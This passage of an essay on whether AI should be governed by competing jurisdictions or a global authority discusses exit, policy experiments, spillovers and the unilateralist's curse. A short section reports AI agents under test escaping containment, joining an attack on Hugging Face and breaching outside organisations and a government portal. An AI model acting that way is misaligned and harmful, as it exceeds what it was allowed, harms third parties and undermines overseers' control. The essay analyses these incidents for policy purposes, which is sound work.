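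If regulators can break ranks, a valuable favour tempts one of them to license a competitor, so $\psi$ falls as $r$ rises. In a simple version of the model this can open the market to everyone, which is what optimists about exit hope for. Tarko and Farrant think a different version is more realistic:

$$\psi = e^{-c/\alpha} + e^{-r/\beta}.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly enforcement weakens as its cost and the value of the favour rise. Suppose that, in millions of dollars, $\rho = 100$, $c = 2$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 20$. The regulator gains about 12 by licensing one firm, 56 by licensing 13, and only 38 by licensing 30, so it will stop at 13 even if 30 firms want to enter. Customers get more competition than they would under a single regulator, but 17 firms are shut out and the other 13 still spend money on lobbying. The model is best treated as an illustration, because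 the two terms in $\psi$ can add up to more than one, which is impossible for a probability.

Large firms gain the most from this kind of choice because they can afford to search for the best regulator. Many regulators can also be worse than one if a firm needs permission from all of them. Tarko and Farrant give the example of merchants on the Rhine, who paid a toll at each port until political integration ended the separate tolls and made shipping cheaper.

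### Who can leave in AI

A trained model is a file, so it is the easiest part of an AI business to move. Unspent money is nearly as mobile. A data centre and its power connection can't be moved, though the company may still be able to rent computing power abroad. Researchers can move if they get visas and are willing to move their families, but if only part of a team goes, it may lose some of the tacit skill its members share.

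Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe how Google avoided liability in the European Union by moving one activity abroad rather than the whole company. It scanned books in the United States, where copyright law allowed this as fair use, and then showed extracts to readers in Europe. An AI company could similarly train a model in a permissive country and sell it in a strict one.

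Governments can respond to exit by extending their laws abroad. After an American court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 to require such disclosures. The EU's AI Act also applies to some foreign developers. Lancieri and colleagues think companies evade rules fairly rarely, partly because they know governments can extend their laws in this way. A company that refuses to comply may have to give up the market, as Google and Meta did in China. So the governments of a few large markets can make exit much less useful even without a global authority.

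People whom AI might harm often have no exit. If a foreign laboratory creates a danger that spreads everywhere, they can't escape it by moving to another country, and they can't vote where the laboratory is. Governments that compete for AI companies have little reason to consider them. Lancieri and colleagues see a similar problem in Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore some of the harm. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched Ireland's incentives.

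### What the California veto shows about the threat to leave

Fear of losing AI companies may have helped defeat SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Lancieri and colleagues write that technology companies successfully used the innovation race to press him for a veto. A month before the veto, OpenAI had warned that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that moving wouldn't help a company, because the bill covered developers that did business in California wherever they were based.

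The evidence that this fear caused the veto is weak. Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his stated objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings. Several members of Congress had also opposed the bill, so he had other political reasons to reject it. OpenAI's warning was a prediction about other people, which is much weaker evidence than a plan to relocate.

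If the warning did influence him, it did so even though companies could not have escaped the bill by leaving the state. Politicians may respond to a threat of exit without checking whether exit is possible. This makes the threat more powerful, but the rules it defeats may not be bad.

### Losing exit for one activity

Suppose every state that matters agreed to the same limit on large training runs and nothing else. People and companies could still move for any other reason, so most of Somin's case against a world state wouldn't apply. But if the limit were too strict, no country could attract developers by allowing more, and nobody would see what larger models could do.

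Developers would still have a voice, probably a loud one, since they are few and rich, but they couldn't back up their complaints by threatening to train elsewhere. People who would have benefited from models that weren't built might never know to complain.

Officials could also demand more from developers. The firm in the earlier example would leave if its government overcharged it by more than \$15 million a year. If no other country could allow its work, the firm would have to comply or give up the work, and officials could demand nearly all of the \$100 million it earned. They might ask for money, or for a model that refuses to criticise them. Losing exit therefore strengthens the case for a general rule rather than a licence that officials can refuse.

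States might keep some ability to withdraw from global regulation. In the Cato Unbound discussion, Drezner suggests that international bodies may perform better if they fear that great powers will leave for a rival body. He also warns that this could leave nobody able to solve problems such as pandemics. An AI treaty that any state could leave after a year's notice would preserve this check, but a developer could then wait for one government to withdraw.

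The loss would be small if the limit affected only a handful of companies and everyone else could keep using any model they liked. It would be much larger if hospitals, banks and newspapers came to depend on models that needed a single authority's approval, because even people who had never trained a model couldn't escape that authority's decisions by emigrating.

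## What competing jurisdictions learn from one another

Rival governments can restrain one another even when nobody moves, because voters compare what their government provides with what people in similar countries get, and support or oppose it accordingly. Majone (2014), in *Policy Harmonization*, attributes this idea to the economist Pierre Salmon. The economist Albert Breton thought the Iron Curtain was evidence that such comparisons matter, since communist governments worked hard to prevent them. If the whole world followed one rule, voters would have nothing to compare it with.

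### Policies as guesses

Vanberg and Kerber (1994), in *Institutional Competition Among Jurisdictions*, apply Hayek's account of competition as discovery to governments. They treat a law as a guess, like a firm's new product. If the law works well, people and investment arrive, and other governments copy it. Differences between jurisdictions are therefore useful, because a wider range of guesses is more likely to include a good one.

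Wohlgemuth (2007), in *Learning through Institutional Competition*, argues that governments learn more from experiments run in parallel than from those run one after another. If each trial takes five years, five governments can test five policies in five years. A single government would need twenty-five years to test them in turn, and by then the economy would have changed so much that it would be difficult to compare the first trial with the last.

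For governments to learn from one another in this way, five conditions have to hold:

1. They adopt different policies.
2. Outsiders can see the results in time to use them.
3. Conditions are similar enough for outsiders to tell whether the policy caused the results.
4. Governments are willing to copy successes and abandon failures.
5. Everyone survives the failures.

Vanberg and Kerber acknowledge that competition between governments is an imperfect way to find better policies. People judge policies by how well they seem to work, and they can be wrong. Politicians have less reason than entrepreneurs to look for better policies, because nobody owns a country and keeps the profit from improving it. Governments can also compete by closing their markets or invading their neighbours. Vanberg and Kerber therefore want rules for competition between governments, and suggest that the United Nations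 could help define them.

Americans often call the states "laboratories", after a 1932 opinion by Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. He wrote that a state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country", but this isn't true when a policy has dangerous effects beyond the state's borders.

### Waiting for someone else to try

Even when experiments are safe, governments may run too few of them. The classic account is Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980). As later economists describe it, politicians seeking reelection have little reason to take risks with policy when they can wait and copy what works elsewhere.

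Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, used a mathematical model to compare how much local and central governments experiment. Local governments choose between a familiar policy and an uncertain new one, and they can see the results of their neighbours' trials. A central government has to use the same policy everywhere, but it takes into account what every region would learn from a trial. In the model, the central government experiments more if a policy that works in one region is likely to work in the others. Its advantage grows with the number of regions, because each local government has more neighbours to wait for. But if there are several new policies to try, local governments may experiment more, since each learns more by testing something its neighbours haven't tested.

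The model's implications for AI depend on the question. A safety test's ability to catch dangerous AI systems depends little on where it is run, so governments would be tempted to wait for others to do the testing, and a joint programme might test more than they would separately. The best way to use AI in schools probably varies a lot between countries, so a uniform trial would be less useful.

The model doesn't measure what governments do, and evidence on that is thin. Taylor (2007), in *Political Decentralization and Technological Innovation*, noted that social scientists had widely accepted the advantages of decentralisation without rigorously testing them. He compared countries' patents, scientific publications and high-technology exports, and found little evidence of an overall relationship with how centralised their governments were. But Taylor tested whether decentralised countries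 invent more technology, and they might still be better at finding good policies.

### Experiments that nobody else can use

Callander and Harstad (2015) found in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* that independent governments may deliberately choose experiments that are of little use to their neighbours.

In a hypothetical case, two states are each considering a new health programme. A successful programme is worth \$100 million to a state that adopts it. A trial costs \$30 million and has a 50 percent chance of success. A state on its own would run the trial, because the expected benefit is \$50 million. But if its neighbour is already running one, a second trial helps only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The chance of that is 25 percent, so the expected benefit is only \$25 million, and the state will wait. If the states are identical, waiting leaves them worse off together,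 because a second trial would be worth \$25 million to each, or \$50 million in total.

The states may also want different things from a health programme, so that copying the neighbour means accepting a worse fit. Let $p$ be a trial's chance of success and $k$ its cost. Let $m$ be how much worse the neighbour's programme suits a state than its own does, with $k$ and $m$ both measured as shares of the value of a success. A state will run its own trial alongside its neighbour's if

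$$p(1-p) + p^2m \geq k.$$

The first term is the chance that only the state's own trial succeeds. The second is the gain when both trials succeed and the state can keep a programme that suits it. In the example, the condition is $0.25 + 0.25m \geq 0.3$, so $m$ must be at least 0.2, or \$20 million.

If copying the other state's programme would cost a state only \$10 million because it fits less well, each state has a reason to make its own programme less attractive to the other, so that the other runs its own trial instead of waiting to copy. Both end up testing programmes that they don't much like. If the cost of a bad fit rises with the square of the distance between programmes, each state can expect to gain \$37.5 million after paying for its trial. Each would expect \$42.5 million if both tested the programme they preferred, and slightly more if they chose programmes closer together.

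Callander and Harstad then add a central government that will eventually impose one of the two programmes on both states, which creates what they call a policy tournament. Each state wants its own programme to win, so it has a reason to run a trial and to choose something moderate enough for the central government to accept. Imposing one programme does harm in itself, because at least one state may have to use a programme that suits it badly, but the prospect of it can lead to better trials beforehand. In their model, that prospect encourages experiments when trials usually fail and discourages them when trials usually succeed, since a state might succeed and still have to give up its programme.

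This supports a treaty that follows national experiments, but not one that fixes the rules before anyone has tried them. The model also ends once the centre has chosen a policy, but governments would have to keep revising a rule on AI, and after harmonization they would no longer have rival policies to learn from.

Officials may not want to wait for the results anyway. Majone distinguishes between harmonization that governments agree on in advance and harmonization that emerges from competition. The European Union could have tried the second kind after 1979, when its court ruled in the *Cassis de Dijon* case that a product sold lawfully in one member state could generally be sold in the others. Supporters hoped national rules would compete and the better ones would spread. Majone reports that politicians and officials never let this competition seriously challenge rules made in Brussels.

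### China's controlled experiments

Strumpf assumed that a central government has to treat every region alike. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, object that central governments can and do vary policy by region. In China, the outstanding example, the central government has for decades let selected localities try out reforms, and has extended many of them to the whole country.

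In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2025) studied how much the government learned from its policy experiments. They used 19,812 government documents to build a database of 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. They asked whether the trial sites were typical of the country, and whether local officials behaved as they would under a national policy.

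Wang and Yang reported in an earlier version of their paper that more than 80 percent of China's policy experiments took place in localities that were more economically developed than average. Local politicians also put extra effort and resources into making the trials succeed, which nobody could repeat nationwide. The central government didn't fully allow for either bias in interpreting the results, so its national policies may have been worse than the trials suggested. For example, a training scheme might raise wages by 8 percent in a rich county whose leader wants a promotion, but by only 2 percent in a poor county where no career depends on it.

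China's record weakens the claim that a global authority would end experiments. A central body can order hundreds of trials at once, and could in principle choose the sites at random, which rival governments never do. But the people who run the trials also want to please the central body, and it can stop allowing trials. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traces how policies spread using millions of policy documents from 2004 to 2020, and finds that a turn toward central control after 2013 reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost.

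Independent governments don't run clean experiments either. Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, note that American policy experiments vary greatly in how well they control for other influences. An American governor has as much reason as a Chinese mayor to exaggerate a success. The difference is that her rivals can publicly say she is exaggerating, and other states don't have to adopt her policy.

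### Europe's rival states

The most ambitious claim for competition between governments is that it made Europe rich. David Hume wrote in 1742 that nothing favours learning more than "neighbouring and independent states connected together by commerce and policy". Several modern historians have extended the idea to economic growth. European rulers wanted merchants, craftsmen and scholars, who could move to a neighbouring state if a ruler robbed or silenced them. Inventors and explorers had more than one possible patron. After Portugal's king turned Columbus down, Columbus could still ask Spain's monarchs. A single European emperor could have ended the project by refusing.

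Political division may have helped Europe, but it can't by itself explain when growth began. Western Europe was divided for well over a thousand years after Rome fell, yet sustained growth in average incomes began only around 1800. India was also divided among rival states for much of the eighteenth century and didn't industrialise then.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr's partial answer is that European scholars shared a lively international culture of letters and printed books, so a thinker banned by one ruler could still find readers elsewhere. This fits Hume's full sentence, which describes the states as both independent and connected. If Mokyr is right, rival governments learn little from one another unless information about their results crosses borders.

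### AI laws as experiments

Learning from other jurisdictions depends on governments trying different policies, and the European Union, the United States and China have done so with AI. The EU passed one broad law, while the US federal government left most rules to companies, courts and the states. Since August 2023, China has required companies to assess and register chatbots before offering them to the public if the chatbots could influence public opinion. It is much harder to say what anyone has learned from these differences.

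China's experience shows that registration before release doesn't prevent a country from building strong models, since DeepSeek and other Chinese developers came close to the American frontier under it. But the rules deal heavily with political content and exempt research that isn't offered to the public, so other countries can learn little from them about what a safety licence or a limit on training would do.

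The clearest lesson from Europe so far is administrative. The EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, originally due in August 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Europe had few large technology companies long before it passed the Act in 2024, though critics often blame regulation for its shortage of leading AI companies. The legal scholar Anu Bradford puts more blame on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a fragmented single market. American companies have built most of the leading models under light regulation, but they also had far more money to invest and easier access to advanced chips than their Chinese rivals.

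The three experiments also affect one another. An American company may sell the same model in Paris and Denver, so a European rule can change what Americans use, and Europeans benefit from models developed under American rules. This makes it harder to tell which rules caused which results, as it would be in a medical trial if patients in the two groups shared their pills.

Italy provided a cleaner test in 2023, when action by its privacy regulator led to ChatGPT being blocked there for about four weeks while it stayed available in similar countries. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Their first paper found that Italian output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered as people found ways around the block. A later paper with more than 36,000 users found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more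 and better work during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. These findings don't support a simple conclusion about productivity, even though the ban was sudden and the comparison group was good.

Rare disasters are even harder to learn about by comparing countries. If a country's rules leave a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe each year, it has a 95 percent chance of getting through five years safely, since $0.99^5 \approx 0.95$. With rules ten times safer, the figure is 99.5 percent. Observers would therefore learn almost nothing about which rules were better from five years without a catastrophe. Governments can learn from one another about compliance costs and common accidents well before they can learn about the dangers that most worry supporters of a global limit.

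American states often copy one another's laws before seeing how they work. Strumpf recounts how ten states copied a 1931 California trade law word for word, including two serious typographical errors. In December 2025 New York's governor signed a law on frontier AI after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's, which had not yet taken effect. The similarity made compliance easier for companies, but New York could not have learned anything from how the California law worked. Colorado passed the first broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024 but postponed its start from February to June 2026, so for two years other states could study only the arguments about it.

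### One rule for the country but not for the world

Since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to end much of this variety by *pre-emption*, the use of federal law to override state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the provision, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

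Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override many state AI laws. Congress had not enacted one by the end of November.

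Some people who want a single American rule strongly oppose a global one. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "globalist regulation." His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Three months later, the executive order assigned Kratsios and David Sacks to draft the proposal to override state laws.

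The administration argues partly that companies can't cope with fifty sets of rules. But a company that sells AI worldwide faces many more than fifty, so the same reasoning supports a global rule. The White House also argued in March that states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is inherently interstate and affects national security, but AI development is just as inherently international. Someone who supports a national rule but opposes a global one could reply that conditions and values differ less between Ohio and Oregon than between Ohio and China, so a national rule would fit better and sacrifice fewer useful experiments. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much the rules should vary from place to place, which differs across uses of AI.

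The administration's most consistent reason for opposing separate state regulation of AI is its wish to beat China, which Trump has warned will easily catch up if each state sets its own rules. This treats competition between nations as a race, and a country can sensibly want unity at home to win one. But the argument has little to do with discovering better policies, so someone who relies on it can't also reject a treaty on the grounds that governments need to learn from one another's experiments. They would have a stronger case for accepting national rules but not global ones if they argued, as Somin does, that people can leave the United States but not the world. Americans can also vote out a Congress that makes a bad national rule.

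People who defend state AI laws while asking for a global treaty need a principle too, and they can base one on spillovers. States could decide how employers and banks may use AI on their residents, because those residents would bear most of the consequences. Rules on training frontier models would belong at a higher level, because a disaster could spread anywhere. Trump's order doesn't follow this division, since the state law it singled out for criticism was Colorado's, which covers decisions such as hiring and lending. That law might oblige a developer elsewhere to change a product it sells in Colorado, but if the law is a mistake, most of the people it harms will be Coloradans, who can repeal it.

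## When one jurisdiction's experiment endangers all the others

The case for competition between governments is strongest when each government's mistakes mostly hurt its own residents, as Colorado's would. Economists have worked out roughly how large a spillover must be before a higher level of government does better.

### When the decentralization theorem reverses

The standard result is the *decentralization theorem*, which the American economist Wallace Oates published in 1972. If a public service benefits only local people and costs the same whoever supplies it, local governments that each supply the amount their residents want do at least as well as a central government that supplies the same amount everywhere. They do better whenever places want different amounts.

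A central government with perfect information could give each place what it wanted. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gave two reasons why this is unlikely. Central agencies find it hard to know what people in each locality want, which is the knowledge problem, and voters press for equal treatment.

Spillovers can reverse the result. Suppose two countries are deciding how strictly to contain dangerous microbes in their laboratories. Country $i$ chooses strictness $g_i$ and its neighbour chooses $g_j$. Country $i$'s net benefit is

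$$a_i(g_i + s g_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}g_i^2,$$

where $a_i$ is how much it values containment and $s$ is the spillover. If $s = 0$, the neighbour's laboratories don't affect it, and if $s = 1$, they matter as much as its own. A country that considers only itself chooses $g_i = a_i$, but the best choice for both together is $a_i + s a_j$. Let $\bar a$ be the average of the two values and $d$ each country's distance from it. Compared with the best possible outcome, separate decisions lose $s^2(\bar a^2 + d^2)$, and the best uniform rule loses $(1-s)^2 d^2$.

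If $\bar a = 10$ and $d = 4$, separate decisions cause no loss when there is no spillover, while a uniform rule causes a loss of 16. When $s = 0.3$, the loss is 10.4 under separate decisions and only 7.8 under the uniform rule. The two losses are equal at a spillover of about 0.27, and above 0.5 the uniform rule is better no matter how much the countries differ. But this assumes the central authority knows the right level. If it missed that level by 2 when $s = 0.3$, the loss under the uniform rule would rise to 11.8, and the countries would do better on their own.

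Even large spillovers don't always call for central control. A central government can instead subsidize local services that help outsiders. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, also describe models that need no central intervention. In one, a community that raises taxes drives polluting firms away and suffers less from their pollution, which offsets its usual temptation to keep taxes low. Agrawal and colleagues think such models may be idiosyncratic exceptions. The effect in the pollution model wouldn't help against a danger that is equally bad at any distance, because a country gains nothing by driving it abroad. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) adds that a larger spillover can even reduce the advantage of central control if local governments spend more than a central one would and their neighbours share the benefit.

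Oates advised giving each task to the lowest level of government whose territory includes the task's benefits and costs. For a laboratory that could start a pandemic, that territory is the whole world. But he called such advice a guideline, and he was mostly writing about countries that already had a central government.

### What it costs to agree

Nations would first have to agree on a central authority, and reaching agreement has its own costs. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock divided the costs a person expects from any activity into *external costs*, which other people's actions impose on her, and *decision-making costs*, which come from taking part in the decision herself. If a group can act only with everyone's consent, she can veto anything that would harm her, so her external costs fall to zero. But decision-making costs rise with the number of people who have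 to agree.

*The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of the book, attributes this to bargaining. Each party hides how much it wants a deal to get a larger share of the gains. Under unanimity, any member can hold up all the others, while under majority rule they can replace a stubborn member with someone else. In some American towns, for example, the owners of 20 percent of the nearby property can block an exception to the zoning rules. Getting consent from the other 80 percent is much easier than getting it from everyone.

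Buchanan and Tullock applied the same comparison to the size of the group. The group should add another jurisdiction as long as the harm from leaving it out exceeds the added burden of including it in decisions.

Suppose twenty countries could host a dangerous activity, and some of them form a group to regulate it. Each country outside the group imposes \$10 billion of expected harm on the members. If a group of $n$ countries that requires unanimity spends $n^2/2$ billion dollars on reaching decisions, the tenth member adds \$9.5 billion to that cost and the eleventh adds \$10.5 billion, so the group should stop at ten. If majority voting reduced the cost to $n^2/8$ billion dollars, even the twentieth member would add less than \$5 billion, so all twenty should join. But the authority itself would then become a source of external costs, because a majority could outvote any member.

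### Total effort, best effort and weakest effort

That example assumes that every country left out adds the same amount of harm. For some dangers, leaving out one country is almost as bad as leaving out ten. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways separate efforts can combine. Suppose three countries contribute 5, 3 and 1. If they are cutting carbon emissions, the world gets the sum, 9. If their laboratories are searching for a vaccine, one success is enough, so the world gets the best effort, 5. If they share an island and each builds part of its sea wall, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so they get only the weakest effort, 1.

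Voluntary action usually supplies too little of a public good. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall tends to be smaller for weakest-link goods, where the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets, and larger for best-shot goods, where the largest contribution does. If islanders each build part of a sea wall, one who builds his part too low floods himself along with everyone else, and he can't rely on his neighbours' higher sections. With a vaccine, everyone is tempted to wait for someone else to find it. The weakest-link result supports the case for doing without a global authority, but only if countries want roughly the same level of protection. A country that can't afford good containment, or doesn't believe in the danger, sets the level for everyone.

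Other countries can sometimes help the weakest one. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem because the disease could return from any country where it still circulated. The World Health Organization coordinated vaccination, though it could not compel governments, and the Soviet Union donated much of the vaccine. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977. The following year the weakest link was in a rich country, when a photographer at a medical school in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had apparently escaped from a laboratory there.

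AI involves both kinds of good. Research on making AI safe is mostly a best-shot good, since other developers can copy a technique that works. It benefits from many independent attempts, although governments may not fund enough of them. Keeping everyone from building a system that could kill people worldwide is a weakest-link good, and a global rule can add much more there.

### The most optimistic of twenty governments

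Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of twenty nations could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, lowering the average temperature by almost one degree. Although all twenty want what is best for the world, the government with the most favourable opinion of the project decides the outcome, and it is also the one most likely to have overestimated the project's value. Bostrom and his colleagues call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*.

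If a project is harmful and each of $N$ governments independently has a probability $p$ of wrongly judging it safe, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

If twenty governments each have an independent probability $p = 0.05$ of making the mistake, the probability that at least one makes it is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. For a single authority with the same judgement, the probability would be 0.05.

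The probability $p$ depends on how harmful the project is relative to how badly governments misjudge it. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each government's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is $-1$ and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, $p$ is about 16 percent, and with four governments the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent. If the true value is $-3$, the chance that any of twenty governments goes ahead is less than 3 percent, because few errors are that large. If the standard deviation is also 3, that chance rises to 97 percent. The curse is therefore worst for new technologies whose effects are very hard to estimate.

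The assumption of independence probably exaggerates the danger, because governments read the same research and copy one another's advisers. If the twenty governments followed only five separate sources of advice, the figure would fall from 64 to 23 percent. Frontier AI also involves few governments. If only the United States and China were deciding, the figure would be about 10 percent.

The same formula supports competition when the project is good. Suppose each of the twenty jurisdictions has only a 5 percent chance of recognising a valuable idea. The chance that at least one of them tries it is again 64 percent, while a single authority would reject it 95 percent of the time.

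Suppose twenty governments decide independently which projects to allow, and each approves half of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones. Almost every good project will then go ahead somewhere, but so will 64 percent of the bad ones. If good and bad projects are equally common, twenty governments do better than one only if the benefit of a good project is at least 1.2 times the harm of a bad one. This is easy to satisfy when every country can copy a success and a failure hurts only the country that tried it, but may be impossible when a failure could kill people everywhere.

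Vetoes reverse the problem. If a treaty needs all twenty governments to ratify it, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, a good treaty has a 64 percent chance of failing. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A world body that required unanimity would therefore rarely impose a bad rule, but it would often fail to adopt a good one.

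Governments could avoid the unilateralist's curse without a world authority if they all wanted the same thing. Each could demand a wider margin of safety before acting alone, much as a sensible bidder offers less than she thinks an item is worth, because winning the auction suggests that she overestimated it. They could also agree to wait, as American biologists did in 1974 when they paused their work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar the next year settled on guidelines. Deferring to national laws wouldn't work, because the country with the most favourable view of a project would be the most likely to allow it.

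Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who defied the majority have often brought about progress, and that universal caution might not have improved history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that acting alone does far more good than harm in most fields. It makes an exception for fields such as weapons technology, but argues that people there already understand the danger and that well-meaning individuals account for little of it. The essay gives a good reason not to apply the curse to science in general, but its argument is weaker for AI, where well-informed people disagree about how dangerous the technology is and many developers say they are acting for everyone's benefit.

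### Whether one invention could ruin everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far, he wrote, people have drawn mostly beneficial inventions and some mixed ones. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nuclear weapons require plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from household materials, cities might not have lasted long after the discovery.

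Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing terrible things, the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary enough that someone would use a dangerous invention destructively. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population. He claimed only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. History can't settle the question, since nobody would be around to study it if an earlier invention had ended civilisation.

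If he is right, having many independent inventors is a liability for some technologies, and a government that polices its own territory perfectly is still exposed to dangers from other jurisdictions. His remedies are far more intensive policing and stronger global governance, which would create dangers of their own.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that such spillovers are common. In response to the worry that harms to third parties will overwhelm markets as the population grows, they say this would require local harms to reach everyone everywhere, which they think is "almost never true". The risk of a car crash, for example, falls on people near the road. They add that the spillovers most likely to reach everyone are good ones, such as scientific discoveries, and that better technology may make it easier for people to measure harms and bargain over them.

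Critics of global regulation are right that global harms are rare, so anyone who wants a global rule should have to show that the danger is global. But damage to the ozone layer and COVID-19 affected nearly every country, and one such harm can outweigh thousands of car crashes. Bargaining is also least likely to work for global harms because every exposed person would have to take part, which in Buchanan and Tullock's account is the hardest kind of agreement to reach. And no company could compensate the victims of a global disaster.

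### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

Fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests reached almost everyone, though for most people the harm was small. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Smaller amounts from this and hundreds of other tests spread around the world. The UN's scientific committee on radiation later estimated that the average annual dose peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, roughly a twentieth of natural background radiation.

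In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground, as long as no radioactive debris left their territory. The ban targeted the spillover across borders and let the parties keep learning about weapons at home. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Nobody had to decide which weapons were worth developing. Other countries could also detect atmospheric explosions from a distance.

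France and China refused to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty, so it wasn't a fully global authority, and together they carried out several dozen more atmospheric tests. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and France moved its tests underground after 1974. China's last atmospheric test was in 1980. Because the harm from fallout depends on the total amount, the treaty still prevented most of it without these two countries. A similar treaty against engineered pandemics could fail completely because one country stayed out.

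Governments also had years of evidence before they signed the test ban, including measurements of radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth. The ban is good evidence that rival states can agree on a narrow rule against a harm they have already seen, but weaker evidence that they could do so for a danger that might do most of its damage the first time.

### AI agents that left their tests

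METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 700 AI agents OpenAI was testing took part in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. Agents being tested also reached an Australian government portal, although Australians had no vote on how foreign laboratories run their tests.

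These spillovers crossed borders but didn't reach everyone. People could identify the affected organisations and trace the agents to a developer, so the countries involved could deal with the harm through liability and prompt warnings. The United States and Canada settled an earlier cross-border dispute without a global regulator. When fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms in Washington State, the two countries went to a tribunal, which held Canada responsible in 1941.

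The incidents are more worrying as evidence about $p$. Two leading companies thought they had confined their agents and were wrong within a few months of each other, so a 5 percent chance of misjudging a test may be too low an estimate. A more capable system that escaped in the same way might also do harm that nobody could contain or trace.

### Which AI hazards are global

| Hazard | Who would bear the harm | Reach |
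|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring or lending software | Applicants where employers and banks use it | Local |
| Bad advice from a medical chatbot | Mostly its users | Local |
| A pandemic that someone engineers with AI's help | People in every country | Global |
| An AI system that humans can't control or shut down | Potentially everyone | Global if it happens, but experts dispute how likely it is |
| Cyberattacks by AI agents | Owners and users of the systems they attack | Disputed |
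| Competitive pressure to replace people with AI | Workers, and perhaps whole societies | Disputed |

Local hazards can still occur in every country, but each government can deal with its own cases.

Cyberattacks are harder to classify because most have a limited number of victims, but a few spread far beyond their target. In 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine, also disabled computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk and many other firms. If AI makes such attacks more common, countries with good defences may still suffer when foreign suppliers fail.

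Competitive pressure does no physical damage across borders, and economists don't usually count losses from competition as spillovers that need correcting, because customers gain when a cheaper producer wins. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives a reason to take competitive pressure more seriously. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported larger populations, which tended to win fights over land. Farming spread almost everywhere, though most people would probably not have chosen it. Similarly, a country that handed its economy or army to AI might force its rivals to do the same. Assadi thinks a world government or strong coordination among states could prevent this. Technology that favoured defence could too, because a country that was easy to defend could ignore its rivals' choices.

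People also disagree about AI models that developers publish for anyone to download. Once copies have spread, no government can recall them, so a country that allows publication makes the decision for every other country. The benefits spread just as widely, to researchers and small companies that couldn't have trained such a model themselves. For most models today, these benefits probably outweigh the harm. They would not for a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and once one country allowed its publication, the others could no longer prevent its spread.

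## The errors of a single world authority

A single authority could stop one reckless country from publishing a dangerous model, but if it made a mistake, every country would make it too. Critics say that centralization replaces many small errors, which people elsewhere can notice and avoid, with one large error that nobody outside can expose or correct. They warn of at least three dangers: a common rule that leads everyone into the same mistake, an institution that slowly decays because it has no rivals, and a tyranny that nobody can flee. Only the shared mistake can be studied in a real case, because there has never been a world government.

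### How banks everywhere came to hold the same assets

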